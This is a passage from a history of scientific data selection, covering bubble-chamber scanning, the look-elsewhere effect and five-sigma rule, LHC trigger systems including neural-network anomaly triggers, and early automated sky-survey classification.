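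A missing bubble removes only one vote from a line, and votes from stray bubbles are mostly scattered across different lines, so the method works well despite gaps and dirt. It is also fast, since trying 100 slopes for each of 10,000 points takes a million calculations, while comparing every pair of points would take about 50 million comparisons. Tracks curve in a magnetic field, but a short enough piece of one is almost straight. Later versions describe a line by its angle and its distance from a fixed point, which avoids the infinite slope of a vertical line.

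### Keeping people in the loop

By the early 1960s, physicists disagreed about how much of this work machines should do. In *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, the historian Galison (1992) argues that every proposed solution to the flood of photographs was also a claim about what it meant to be a physicist. Alvarez preferred machines that took over the tedious parts and left pattern recognition to a human operator, because people are good at it. Lew Kowarski, who ran data handling at CERN, wanted machines to take over one human task after another until the work was fully automated.

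QUEST, a Berkeley system for events that the standard programs could not handle, was an unusual example of the first approach. A physicist at a typewriter entered a suggestion for what the particles might be, and within seconds the computer returned a measure of how well it fitted the event. The physicist could then try other particles or cut off part of a track that looked wrong.

Humphrey and Rosenfeld admitted that computers were still rather bad at recognising patterns compared with people, but guessed that within a few years machines would scan and measure millions of triads a year without human help. One planned automatic system would be the cheapest of those they compared if it performed as claimed.

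By 1966, full automation had made less progress than expected three years earlier. Tautfest (1966), in *Instrumentation for High-Energy Research*, reported that the most successful systems for bubble-chamber film still relied on people. Fully automatic analysis was easier with film from spark chambers, another type of detector, because their photographs had less clutter. At Purdue University, physicists had doubled or tripled the output of their existing measuring machines by connecting them to a computer. The computer checked each measurement while the film was still in place, so the operator could correct a mistake at once instead of finding the same frame again weeks later.

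Alvarez's approach was the better choice for bubble chambers in the 1960s. His Spiral Readers reached their record output with an operator centring every event. Physicists did not test Kowarski's approach on film for much longer, because many experiments were already switching to electronic detectors that sent their signals straight to a computer.

According to Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, physicists who worked with electronic counters objected to Alvarez's "factory-style" bubble chamber. They thought experimenters should build, run and analyse their own experiments, and be able to adjust the apparatus as they went along. In 1963, Alvarez's group had 60 full-time scanning and measuring technicians and only about 20 physicists with doctorates.

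### A discovery that was not on the list

In 1956, before there were professional scanners, Alvarez and his colleagues looked through their own film. They found it so absorbing that someone was always waiting to take over when a colleague's eyes got tired. They were interested in negative K mesons that stopped in the hydrogen, but their beam was poor and produced only about one for every 400 pairs of photographs. Most of the tracks came from pions and muons, which are lighter particles. At first the group recorded only events with strange particles.

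The physicists often saw positive pions come to rest and decay into muons, which left tracks about a centimetre long. They also saw what looked like negative pions doing the same, although earlier experiments had shown that a nucleus captures a negative pion at rest in hydrogen before it can decay. The pions did not seem to have decayed just before stopping either, because the muon tracks should then have varied in length, and they were all about the same.

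Once the group began to keep records of these events, it worked out that the muons had an energy of 5.4 MeV instead of the usual 4.1. The physicists also noticed that a gap of a few millimetres often separated the end of the first track from the start of the second. They had already seen many such gaps without realising it. Alvarez says they had subconsciously assumed that the two tracks were unrelated, since the pictures were so cluttered and nobody had seen anything like this before.

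Harold Ticho, a member of the group, discussed the puzzle over dinner with an astrophysicist, Jack Crawford, who suggested nuclear fusion. They calculated the energy that a proton would release if it fused with a deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, and found that it matched. They could not explain why fusion happened so often, when only about one in 5,000 hydrogen nuclei in the chamber was a deuteron.

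The next day the group visited the physicist Edward Teller, who worked out the rest. The first track belonged to a muon, not a pion. When it stopped, it went into orbit around a proton and formed a tiny neutral atom, which could drift through the liquid without leaving a track. If this atom met a deuteron, the muon switched to it, because a deuteron holds a muon slightly more tightly. The new atom recoiled and drifted on, which explained the gap. It then joined with a proton. Muons are much heavier than electrons and orbit much closer to the nucleus, so the muon held the two nuclei near enough for them to fuse. The energy from the fusion threw the muon out, which made the second track.

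The group tested this by adding more deuterium to the chamber, and saw more fusion, as expected. In two cases, a single muon had set off fusion twice. The physicists briefly thought they had solved the world's energy problems, but better estimates showed that each muon would cause far too few reactions. They also learned that F. C. Frank had proposed the process in 1947 and Yakov Zeldovich had developed the idea.

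The discovery supports letting physicists look at raw data, although they too ignored the gaps at first. Nobody wrote the gaps down until there had been many examples and someone was free to wonder about them. A professional scanner working from a list of strange-particle events would have had no reason to record them. A better beam might also have prevented the discovery, because it would have contained far fewer muons.

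### Too many places to look

By the 1960s, many of the new particles that physicists were finding lived for only about 10⁻²³ seconds, far too short a time to leave a track. The only way to detect one was through the particles it decayed into. Their total energy E and total momentum P give the mass M of whatever they came from (with the speed of light set to 1):

M² = E² − P²

Physicists calculated M for the same combination of particles in many events and plotted the results as a histogram, a bar chart of how many values fall in each mass range. Unrelated particles give a smooth spread of values. If some of the combinations came from a short-lived particle, their values form a bump around its mass. In 1960, Stanley Wojcicki and Bill Graziano, graduate students at Berkeley, found the first short-lived strange particle this way, plotting by hand.

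Soon a program called SUMX did the plotting. A typical run printed a stack of paper three inches thick, with hundreds of histograms and other charts. Alvarez notes that physicists no longer gained anything by choosing carefully which histograms to draw, since they could have the computer plot everything that might matter and then flip through the pages.

This made it easier to find real particles, but also to find bumps that were only chance. Physicists measure the size of a bump in standard deviations, or sigma. If part of a histogram should contain 100 entries on average, the actual count will typically differ by about 10, the square root of 100. A count of 140 is therefore a 4-sigma excess. Chance alone should produce an upward fluctuation that large only about once in 32,000 tries.

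That is less convincing if there were many tries, and Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many there were across the whole field. American laboratories had measured about 1.4 million events in a year, and he guessed about two million worldwide. Each event allowed many combinations of particles. Four outgoing particles, for example, make six pairs and four sets of three, so one event gives ten masses to plot. Rosenfeld counted 35 million combinations in total, which made roughly 15,000 histograms a year, with about 2,500 combinations in a typical histogram.

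He then allowed for ten places in each histogram where a misleading bump could appear, which makes 150,000 chances. (One sentence in his paper mistakenly gives 150,000 as the number of histograms.) Dividing by 32,000 gives between four and five false 4-sigma bumps a year. There would also be about 200 at 3 sigma.

The figure of ten is the weakest part of the estimate. A typical histogram had 40 bars, and a bump could be one, two or more bars wide, so Rosenfeld thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100. At the top of that range, there would be nearly 50 false 4-sigma bumps a year. Physicists made the problem worse by selecting data after they had spotted something. Rosenfeld warned that "a little enthusiasm" was all it took to turn 2 or 3 sigma into 4 or 5.

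He had been reviewing claims for a kind of particle that could not consist of one quark and one antiquark, as the known mesons did. There were about as many claims as he would have expected from chance, and he concluded that none of these particles had good evidence behind it. He was equally doubtful about the kappa, a supposed particle that had turned up as five impressive bumps and several smaller ones. Whenever someone ran an experiment to confirm one of these bumps, it failed to do so, though the larger experiments often found a new kappa bump in a different reaction.

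Berkeley physicists had a simple way to test whether a bump in a histogram could be due to chance. Before the Second World War, Alvarez had used tables of random numbers to draw fake histograms from smooth curves, and they often looked as bumpy as the published ones. At his suggestion, Gerry Lynch wrote a program called GAME to do the same. It took a smooth curve with no bump, generated 100 fake histograms with the same number of events as the real one, and hid the real one among them. The group then asked colleagues to pick out the most striking. The first time, the physicist who had claimed that the bump was real did not know that his own histogram was in the pile. He picked two of the fakes and dismissed the rest, including his own.

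### The trials factor and the five-sigma rule

Rosenfeld's argument has a simple general form. If p is the probability of a large enough fluctuation in any one place, then the probability of not seeing one there is 1 − p. For N independent places, the probability of seeing none at all is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one false bump is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When P is small, it is close to N times p, so looking in ten times as many places makes a false bump about ten times as likely. Physicists call this increase the trials factor and the general problem the look-elsewhere effect. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the example of a histogram with 100 bins, where a 1-in-100 fluctuation in at least one bin is quite likely, with a probability of 63% by the formula.

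The same formula, with Rosenfeld's ten places per histogram, shows how much the meaning of a bump depends on how many histograms people have looked at:

| Histograms examined | Chance of a false 3-sigma bump | Chance of a false 4-sigma bump | Chance of a false 5-sigma bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 74% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 15,000 | Almost certain | 99% | 4% |

A physicist who had examined only one histogram and found a 4-sigma bump would have had good reason to believe in it. Journal readers had no such reason, because they saw the most striking results from everyone's histograms. N, the number of places a bump could appear, is only a rough figure because those places overlap and are not fully independent.

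Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait until a bump reached nearly 5 sigma. He accepted that experimenters would report smaller ones, which might have taken a year's work and a million dollars, but said they should treat anything below about 5 sigma as a reason to repeat the experiment. Suppose they found 140 entries where they expected 100, then collected the same amount of data again. If the bump was real, they should have about 280 entries in total instead of 200, an excess of 5.7 sigma. If it was chance, the new data would probably add about 100, leaving 240 and an excess of only 2.8 sigma.

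Five sigma later became the standard for claiming a discovery in particle physics. It corresponds to a probability of about 3 in 10 million that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, says journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the five-sigma threshold as a convention based on experience with both chance bumps and measurement errors.

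Errors of this second kind are the better reason for keeping such a strict rule today. Lyons (2023) points out in *Five sigma revisited* that if physicists underestimate their main source of error by a factor of two, an ordinary 3-sigma fluctuation looks like a 6-sigma discovery. Analysing more data does not fix this, because the same mistake affects all of it. On the other hand, *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) argues that once physicists have properly allowed for the look-elsewhere effect, a threshold closer to 3 sigma should be enough to convince them that a result is not a chance fluctuation. They would still have to determine whether the cause is new physics or a mistake.

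Using one threshold for everything ignores how plausible each claim was beforehand. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the 5 sigma rule to the particle searches of the 1960s and criticizes some physicists for now applying it without much thought. Lyons thinks 5 sigma is stricter than necessary for confirming a process that established theory predicts. A surprising result from a search in many places may need a higher threshold. Bumps in the data still disappear, as one at 750 GeV did after 2015.

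It is also hard to say what counts as "elsewhere". Lyons suggests that it might be a single analysis for a graduate student and every analysis of the laboratory's data for the head of CERN. Physicists usually avoid the problem by applying the 5-sigma rule to the bump itself, with no correction for the other places they looked, as they did with the Higgs boson. The trials factor is even harder to estimate for machine-learning searches that can pick up many kinds of unexpected signal. Lyons would like physicists to report more than the number of sigma, including where they looked, which errors matter most and how surprising the result is. A group of respected physicists, such as the directors of the large laboratories, might then decide what counts as a discovery.

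## Collider triggers that discard data before anyone sees it, 1970s to 2026

Bubble chamber operators had to release the pressure before each burst of particles arrived, so they could not wait for an interesting collision. Scanners selected the interesting collisions from the film afterwards.

Electronic detectors let physicists select events before recording them. In 1968 Georges Charpak and colleagues at CERN built a gas-filled chamber containing many fine wires at high voltage. A passing particle knocks electrons off the gas atoms, and the electrons drift to the nearest wire and produce an electrical pulse. The pulse immediately shows roughly where the particle went, with no film to develop or measure, so other circuits can use it to decide whether to record the event.

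Colliders made this kind of selection necessary. The liquid in a hydrogen bubble chamber was both target and detector, but in a collider two beams meet inside a vacuum pipe, so the detector has to surround the pipe. Collisions also come much faster. CERN began colliding protons with protons in 1971, and by late 1982 physicists at a later CERN collider were recording only about one collision in a thousand. Among roughly a million recorded events, physicists on the UA1 experiment found their first six candidates for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force.

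The beams of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can cross 240 million times in the six seconds Alvarez's 10-inch bubble chamber needed for each photograph.

### One crossing through the CMS trigger

The LHC's protons travel in bunches, which can cross up to 40 million times a second. Some bunch slots are empty, so the actual rate is closer to 30 million. In 2024 an average crossing at CMS produced 57 collisions. CMS records them together as one event, and software later works out which tracks belong to which collision.

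Keeping the data from every CMS collision would mean storing about 30 terabytes a second, according to Trocino (2025) in *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS*. The Rubin Observatory collects a third of that in a night. Most of the collision data would be of little use, because most collisions are of well-understood kinds. The LHC produces roughly one Higgs boson a second, among more than a billion collisions.

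The first level of the trigger consists of custom electronics that have about 4 microseconds to accept or reject each crossing. They use coarse information from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors, but none from the inner tracker, which measures the paths of charged particles most precisely. Another 160 crossings take place while the electronics work on one, so the detector has to hold the data from all of them in short-term memory. If the trigger accepts a crossing, CMS reads out the whole detector. If not, newer data permanently overwrite the data from that crossing.

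The hardware passes on about 100,000 crossings a second, or one in 400 of the 40 million slots. By 2025 it was passing on 110,000, about one in 270 of the crossings that contained collisions. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) calls this a hard limit, set by how fast the detector's electronics can send out data. At higher rates the readout would be busy more often when a new event arrived, so CMS would lose as much as it gained.

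The second level is software, which in 2025 ran on about 220 machines with 30,000 processor cores and 450 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many similar calculations at once). It uses data from the full detector, including the tracker, and takes an average of 0.42 seconds per event. With 110,000 events arriving every second, about 46,000 are in progress at any moment. The programs run quick checks first and drop an event as soon as it fails one, so only the surviving events go through the slow reconstruction of tracks.

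*Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports that the software kept about 7,000 events a second for physics in a typical 2024 run, or about one crossing in 4,300. CMS had originally planned to keep only about 100 a second (*Commissioning of the CMS High Level Trigger*, 2009). Most of the increase came from better computers and more storage, both of which CMS can buy. But the limit on the hardware level is built into the detector, and faster software cannot recover anything the hardware has rejected.

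### The trigger menu

Physicists call the list of conditions for keeping an event the trigger menu. One entry might require two muons, one with a momentum across the beam of at least 17 GeV and the other at least 8 GeV. Another might require jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon) whose momenta across the beam add up to at least 1,000 GeV. An event needs to meet only one of the conditions. In 2024 the hardware menu had 141 purpose-built algorithms, and the software menu had hundreds.

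All the entries share the same total rate. Low-energy jets are much more common than high-energy ones, so lowering a jet threshold quickly uses up capacity that other physicists wanted for something else. As the LHC's beams became more intense, CMS had to raise some thresholds to keep the rate steady. A light new particle that often decayed into low-energy jets could therefore be plentiful and still go almost unrecorded.

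A trigger menu can also exclude particles by accident. The hardware builds a muon track from signals in several layers of the muon detector, and requires all of them to arrive in the 25-nanosecond window for a single crossing. An ordinary muon travels at nearly the speed of light and covers the three metres between the innermost and outermost layers in about 10 nanoseconds. A heavy particle moving at 30% of the speed of light would need 33 nanoseconds, so its signals would spill into the next window. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026) found that the standard single-muon trigger cannot accept particles slower than about half the speed of light. Other triggers might have caught some of them, but not reliably.

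Bell could search her old charts for more pulsars, but if collisions in CMS had been producing slow, heavy particles since 2010, physicists would have very few old recordings to check.

### Smaller records and delayed processing

The amount of data an experiment has to write is

data per second = events per second × size of each event

so physicists can keep more events if they make each one smaller. CMS calls this scouting. Towards the end of the 2011 run, rising thresholds were about to end its searches for light particles that decay into two jets. The team lowered the thresholds again and, for the extra events, stored little more than the jets that the trigger software had already reconstructed.

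By 2025 scouting was saving about 30,000 events a second at around 10 kilobytes each, or 0.3 gigabytes a second. The 7,000 full events saved each second took about 8 gigabytes. Scouting therefore recorded about four times as many events in about 4% of the space. It also accepted muons down to 3 GeV and jets with a combined total as low as about 300 GeV.

The drawback of scouting is that the raw signals are gone, so physicists cannot rerun the reconstruction with a better calibration or look for something the trigger software did not reconstruct. Scouting gave CMS the first observation of the eta meson, a light and long-known particle, decaying into four muons. But *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (Simsek, 2026) reports that searches for new particles using scouting data, and those using the parked data described below, have found no significant deviation from established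 theory. The searches have ruled out many possibilities that CMS could not test before.

Second-level scouting can only use events that the hardware trigger has already accepted. In 2024 CMS began testing a version that copies data from the hardware trigger before it decides which events to keep. These records are about 10,000 times smaller than normal ones. Even so, CMS had only enough storage to keep unselected data from one lap of the LHC ring in every 15. The search for slow particles used this sample and pieced together tracks from signals up to eight crossings apart. It produced only upper limits on how often such particles appear, but for speeds that earlier searches could not cover.

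CMS can also store full events and process them later, which it calls parking. In 2018 it parked about 10 billion events containing a bottom quark and its antiquark. The trigger selected events with a muon from one of the two, so the decays of the other formed an unbiased sample. This sample was at least 20 times larger than any other of its kind from the same period. As the beams weakened during each run, operators lowered the thresholds to keep the hardware trigger close to its limit. CMS processed the data in 2019, when the collider was shut down.

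Parking data deliberately creates a backlog, which extra computing can clear. Trocino notes that CMS had so far processed all its parked data from the 2022–2026 run promptly. In practice, the parked data had become part of the normal data.

### Software selection at LHCb

LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, studies particles that contain bottom or charm quarks. The LHC makes huge numbers of them, but often with fairly low momentum perpendicular to the beam, so simple momentum thresholds do not separate them well from everything else. LHCb's old hardware trigger could pass on at most a million events a second. *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (2024) explains that this limit would have stopped LHCb from collecting more of the decays it wanted at the higher collision rate planned from 2022. The experiment would have had to raise its thresholds, which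 would have removed about as many good events as the extra collisions supplied.

LHCb therefore removed the hardware trigger. Its computers now receive all 30 million events a second, or 32 terabits of data. *A converged architecture for processing 32 Tbps of physics data in real-time* (Aaij, Agapopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 164 servers, each with two GPUs, that reconstructs the tracks and keeps about one event in 30. The servers had room for a third GPU, and *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025) gives a total of about 500 GPUs.

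The surviving million events a second go into a disk buffer while LHCb calibrates the detector. A second stage of software reconstructs them in full days or sometimes weeks later. It keeps about 250,000 events a second and writes them to tape at roughly 10 gigabytes a second, according to *Minimising Event Size, Maximising Physics* (2025). That averages about 40 kilobytes per event. For some events, LHCb stores only the particles of interest.

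| | CMS | LHCb |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings with collisions, per second | 30 million | 30 million |
| Size of a full event | About 1.5 megabytes | Up to 150 kilobytes |
| Events after the first stage, per second | 110,000 | About 1 million |
| Events stored for physics, per second | 7,000 full and 30,000 reduced | About 250,000, some of them reduced |
| Data stored for physics, per second | About 8 gigabytes | About 10 gigabytes |

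These are close to the final rates for the present detectors, because the run ended on 29 June 2026.

LHCb still discards more than 99% of its events, but it chooses which to keep using data from the whole detector, and physicists can change the selection by rewriting software. CMS could not easily do the same because its events are about ten times as large. Reading them all out would require a network about ten times as big and new electronics in the detector. Aaij and colleagues point out that any fault in LHCb's system loses data for good, whereas most scientific computing jobs can restart after a crash.

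### Training a trigger on ordinary collisions

Someone has to think of a signal before adding it to a trigger menu. In 2024 CMS began taking data with two hardware algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that instead select events unlike ordinary collisions. Both perform this anomaly detection with an autoencoder, a type of neural network.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the measurements of an event into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original measurements from that list. Training adjusts the network to make the difference as small as possible:

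error = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ is an original measurement and xᵢ′ is the rebuilt one. CMS trains the networks on "zero-bias" data, crossings recorded at random without regard to what happened in them. Because the short list cannot hold everything, the network has to rely on patterns that ordinary collisions have in common. It rebuilds those collisions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an event as unusual.

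Suppose each event had only two measurements, and in ordinary collisions the second was always twice the first. The network could store a single number and still rebuild an event with measurements (3, 6) perfectly. An event with measurements (3, 1) breaks the pattern, and the closest the network could get is (1, 2), which gives an error of (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. The error comes from the combination, since 3 and 1 are each ordinary values on their own.

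Real collisions do not follow such an exact rule, and unusual does not mean new. Rare but well-known processes also get high scores.

AXOL1TL receives the momenta and directions of up to 19 objects, such as muons, electrons and jets, that other circuits have already reconstructed. CICADA works earlier in the hardware trigger, before these objects are reconstructed. It treats the energy in the calorimeters as a picture of 18 by 14 pixels, each combining 16 small areas of the detector. CICADA can therefore use information that is lost when the trigger reduces the energy deposits to a few jets and electrons, but it needs a larger network and was harder to install.

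### Answers in 50 to 80 nanoseconds

Most of the 4 microseconds is spent moving signals and reconstructing objects. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (2025) gives a limit of 50 nanoseconds for its stage of the trigger. The networks run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can rewire by loading a new configuration. An FPGA can run many multiplications at once, each in its own circuit, but it has a limited number of circuits. To fit these limits, CMS had to make both networks much smaller.

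In the 2024 version of AXOL1TL, it did this by leaving out the decoder. AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives each number in the short list a mean μ and a spread σ. Besides the rebuilding error, training tries to reduce a second quantity:

½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

This is smallest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. The encoder cannot give every event these values, because the decoder would then have no information from which to reconstruct the event. But ordinary collisions make up nearly all the training data, so their means are fairly close to zero, while those of stranger events tend to be further from zero. CMS used the sum of the squared means, μᵢ², as the anomaly score, which requires only the encoder.

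The fifth version, from 2025, went back to scoring events by their squared reconstruction error and added a new way of extracting features. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that at the same trigger rate it caught more events from most of the simulated signals CMS tried.

The CICADA team used knowledge distillation. They first trained a full-sized autoencoder, the "teacher", and used it to score many events. Then they trained a much smaller "student" network to predict the teacher's score directly from the calorimeter picture. The student, which doesn't have to rebuild the picture, is the only part that runs on the chip.

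Both networks also use less precise numbers. With four binary places, for example, a weight of 0.7134 becomes 0.6875. Such small errors usually have little effect on a score, and shorter numbers need much less circuitry. Software called hls4ml turns the trained network into a circuit design.

As a result, the chips produce an answer in 50 to 80 nanoseconds. That is still two or three times the gap between crossings, so the chips must start on new crossings before finishing earlier ones, like an assembly line.

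### Four billion unusual events

CMS published the first full account of the two algorithms in August 2026, as *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*. During 2024 the algorithms selected more than four billion events, including almost 740 million that no other hardware trigger would have kept. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, puts these extra events at less than 1% of the hardware trigger's total rate.

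AXOL1TL selected nearly all of these events. At the loosest of the three thresholds in CMS's table of event counts, it selected 4.2 billion events and CICADA selected 12 million. However, CICADA ran at that threshold for much less data, 0.59 inverse femtobarns against AXOL1TL's 54.7 (one inverse femtobarn is about 80 trillion collisions).

| AXOL1TL threshold | Events selected | Kept by no other hardware trigger | Share |
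|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million | 17% |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million | 12% |
| Very tight | 0.95 billion | 48 million | 5% |

The higher an event's score, the more likely the ordinary trigger menu had already kept it. The CMS account lists this among the method's limitations, because both algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, favour events with many particles, a lot of energy in jets or a large imbalance of momentum, and physicists wrote triggers for those long ago. In CICADA's smaller sample, the share of events the ordinary menu had missed did not fall steadily as the score rose, but the settings covered different amounts of data. AXOL1TL is probably most useful for the moderately unusual events it selects, many of which fall below the ordinary menu's thresholds.

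There is good evidence that AXOL1TL's scores reflect real physics. When CMS calculated the mass of each pair of muons in the events AXOL1TL had selected, peaks appeared for two well-known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. AXOL1TL favoured the heavier and rarer Z boson more strongly, although nobody had given it information about either particle.

Changing conditions are a problem for both algorithms. Ordinary events can start to look strange if crossings contain more overlapping collisions than in the training data, or if part of the detector ages. CMS adjusts the thresholds to control the rate, and it has to monitor the scores and retrain the networks periodically. *Detecting and Adapting to Distribution Shift in Real-Time Anomaly Triggers* (Agrawal, 2026) proposes tracking the score together with the number of overlapping collisions, which would help show when the detector or the beam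 caused a change.

None of these events is yet evidence for anything new. Known processes occasionally produce odd-looking collisions, so a single one proves very little, and physicists need to compare large samples with what known physics predicts. Vami describes a search of the new sample as the next step. That search may have to be done without much of the raw data, because *Real-Time Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in the CMS Level-1 Trigger* (2025) reports that the selected events go mainly into the scouting streams.

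An earlier CMS search applied five anomaly-detection methods to pairs of jets recorded from 2016 to 2018, kept the 1% of events that each method rated most anomalous, and looked for a bump in the distribution of the pairs' masses. One method trained a classifier to tell events in a narrow mass range from events on either side of it. If there is no new particle in that range, the classifier has no real difference to learn.

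The team tested this kind of training on data known to contain top quarks, without labelling any of them. The classifier found them at more than 10 sigma. From the measurements that most affected its output, the physicists could also work out the particle's mass and that it decayed into three jets of particles, including one from a bottom quark. In the search for new particles, the largest excess was 2.9 sigma, which is not impressive given how many methods and masses were tested. All five methods were more sensitive than a search that ignored the structure of the jets, but less sensitive than one designed for a particular signal.

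ATLAS has been more cautious with its first anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone gives its rate as one event a second at the hardware level, compared with a target of 500 a second, and one every ten seconds after the software stage, compared with a target of 10 a second.

### The High-Luminosity LHC

CERN Courier's *One last dance* (2026) reports that the LHC's last proton beams before its upgrade circulated on 27 June 2026. The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start taking data in 2030. Trocino expects up to 140 overlapping collisions per crossing at first and 200 later, compared with about 63 at the busiest times in 2024 and 2025.

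*The High-Level Trigger for the CMS Phase-2 Upgrade* (2022) sets out what CMS would need. It measures computing power in HS06, a standard processor benchmark in particle physics.

| | Original design | Up to 140 collisions per crossing | Up to 200 collisions per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events passed by the hardware, per second | 100,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Events kept by the software, per second | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
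| Size of a stored event | 1.4 megabytes | 4.3 megabytes | 5.9 megabytes |
| Computing power for the software trigger | 0.7 million HS06 | 17 million HS06 | 37 million HS06 |

At full intensity, the software trigger would handle 7.5 times as many events as in the original design but need 53 times the computing power. Each event would therefore take about seven times as much computing, mainly because signals are much harder to assign to tracks when 200 collisions happen at once. CMS plans to run the track reconstruction entirely on GPUs. Trocino puts the data flow at 51 gigabytes a second, or about 1.8 petabytes in ten hours.

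The hardware trigger will use tracks for the first time. *Tracking Triggers for the HL-LHC* (2020) calculated that without them the planned menu would accept about four million events a second, far more than CMS could read out. Tracks reduce this to about 500,000 because they show much more precisely which particles are worth keeping. The new tracker will have pairs of sensors close together. The angle between the two hits shows how much a particle's path bends, so the detector can ignore particles with low momentum and send out only about a tenth of the data. The time for a decision will rise from 4 to 12.5 microseconds, the time it takes for 500 crossings.

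CMS plans to extend hardware-level scouting to all 40 million crossings a second. Physicists would then have a coarse record of collisions the trigger rejected. If they found something strange in that record, they would usually have to write a new trigger and wait for the same kind of event to happen again.

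## Digital sky surveys and volunteer classifiers, 1990s to 2015

Astronomers who survey the sky can keep all their images, so they don't need anything like a collider trigger. But in the 1990s, those images showed far more objects than anyone could look at.

### SKICAT and the Palomar plates

In the 1990s, Caltech astronomers were still using photographic plates to record the northern sky in three colours for the second Palomar Observatory Sky Survey. The Space Telescope Science Institute scanned the plates into about 3,000 digital images, or three terabytes of data. In *Data-Mining a Large Digital Sky Survey*, Djorgovski, de Carvalho and colleagues expected the images to show more than 50 million galaxies and two billion stars.

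Fayyad, Weir and Djorgovski (1993), in *Automated Analysis of a Large-Scale Sky Survey*, estimated that cataloguing the survey's objects by hand would take tens of person-years. That estimate looks far too low, because they expected at least 550 million objects. At Annie Jump Cannon's rate of three stars a minute, one person working full-time would need about 1,500 years.

The SKICAT program had to separate stars from galaxies. The atmosphere blurs a star's image on a photographic plate into a small disc. Bright galaxies look larger and fuzzier than stars, but faint ones look almost the same. Existing software found each object and measured 40 properties, such as its brightness, area and elongation. SKICAT then sorted the objects with decision trees.

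A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as whether an object covers more area than a star of the same brightness would. A program builds one from labelled examples by finding the test that best separates the classes, then repeating this within each resulting group. As the groups get smaller, the program starts to choose tests that work only by chance. SKICAT therefore built many trees from random subsets of the examples, checked their rules against the remaining examples, and kept the best ones.

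Most of the objects were too faint for an astronomer to classify from the plates, so labelled examples were hard to find. But another telescope had photographed small patches of the same sky with a CCD, an electronic detector that gave sharper images, and Nicholas Weir used these images to label 1,688 objects. The program learned to predict Weir's labels from the plate measurements alone, so it could pick up differences in the plate data that were too subtle for people to see.

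Fayyad, Djorgovski and Weir (1996), in *From Digitized Images to Online Catalogs Data Mining a Sky Survey*, trained the program on three plates and tested it on a fourth, using each of the four as the test plate in turn. On average it classified 94.2% of objects correctly, against 75.6% for a standard decision tree. Two of the measurements compared each object with the blur of a typical star in the same part of the plate. Without them, the error rate of one of the team's tree-building programs rose from about 9% to more than 20%.

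SKICAT could classify objects one magnitude fainter than earlier surveys of this kind could, which tripled the number that astronomers could use. It also saved telescope time when Djorgovski's team searched for very distant quasars, which look just like stars on a plate. Only about one star-like object in a million was such a quasar, and each candidate needed a spectrum, so the team could accept only about ten false candidates for every real one. These quasars have unusual colours that some red galaxies share, but SKICAT was good at removing galaxies. The search needed at most a tenth as many observations as a comparable earlier one, and had found about 30 new quasars when Djorgovski and colleagues described it.

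The SKICAT developers also tried AutoClass, a program that received no labels. Using eight measurements per object, it sorted several hundred objects into two groups of stars and two of galaxies. However, the astronomers had chosen the measurements by hand. Fayyad and colleagues also warned that ordinary methods of this kind would ignore a class as rare as distant quasars.

### The Sloan survey and the shapes of galaxies

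The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000 at Apache Point in New Mexico, used an electronic camera instead of photographic plates. Its telescope could also take 640 spectra at a time. The first data release contained 54,000 spectra, according to *The Third Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*. By June 2005 the survey had recorded 217 million objects and 1,048,960 spectra (*The Fifth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2007)). *The Seventh Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2008) gave totals of 357 million objects and 1,630,960 spectra, or about 220 objects for every spectrum.

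In *When Astronomy Met Computer Science*, Lerner puts the survey's cost at $85 million and notes that astronomers outside the project wrote most of the 2,000 or more papers based on it. Djorgovski told Lerner, "For the first time in history, we cannot examine all our data," though Harvard's collection of half a million plates was probably already too large for astronomers to examine in full.

Software measured the position, brightness and colour of every object in Sloan's images, but it could not reliably recognise galaxy shapes. Most large galaxies are either spirals, which are rotating discs with curved arms, or ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. Astronomers want to know how galaxies become one or the other, and whether they can change.

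Many astronomers used colour as a shortcut for classifying galaxies by shape. Most spirals are blue because they contain hot young stars, while most ellipticals are red. But colour mainly shows whether a galaxy has formed stars recently, and shape depends on how its stars move. Sorting galaxies by colour also makes it impossible to find out how many spirals are red. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) compared two samples of ellipticals and reported signs of star formation in 5% of the sample that astronomers had selected using measured properties such as colour, and in 18% of the sample selected by eye.

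Other shortcuts had similar problems. Astronomers often measured how strongly a galaxy's light is concentrated towards its centre, but this is of little use for detecting spiral arms, which appear as differences in brightness around the galaxy.

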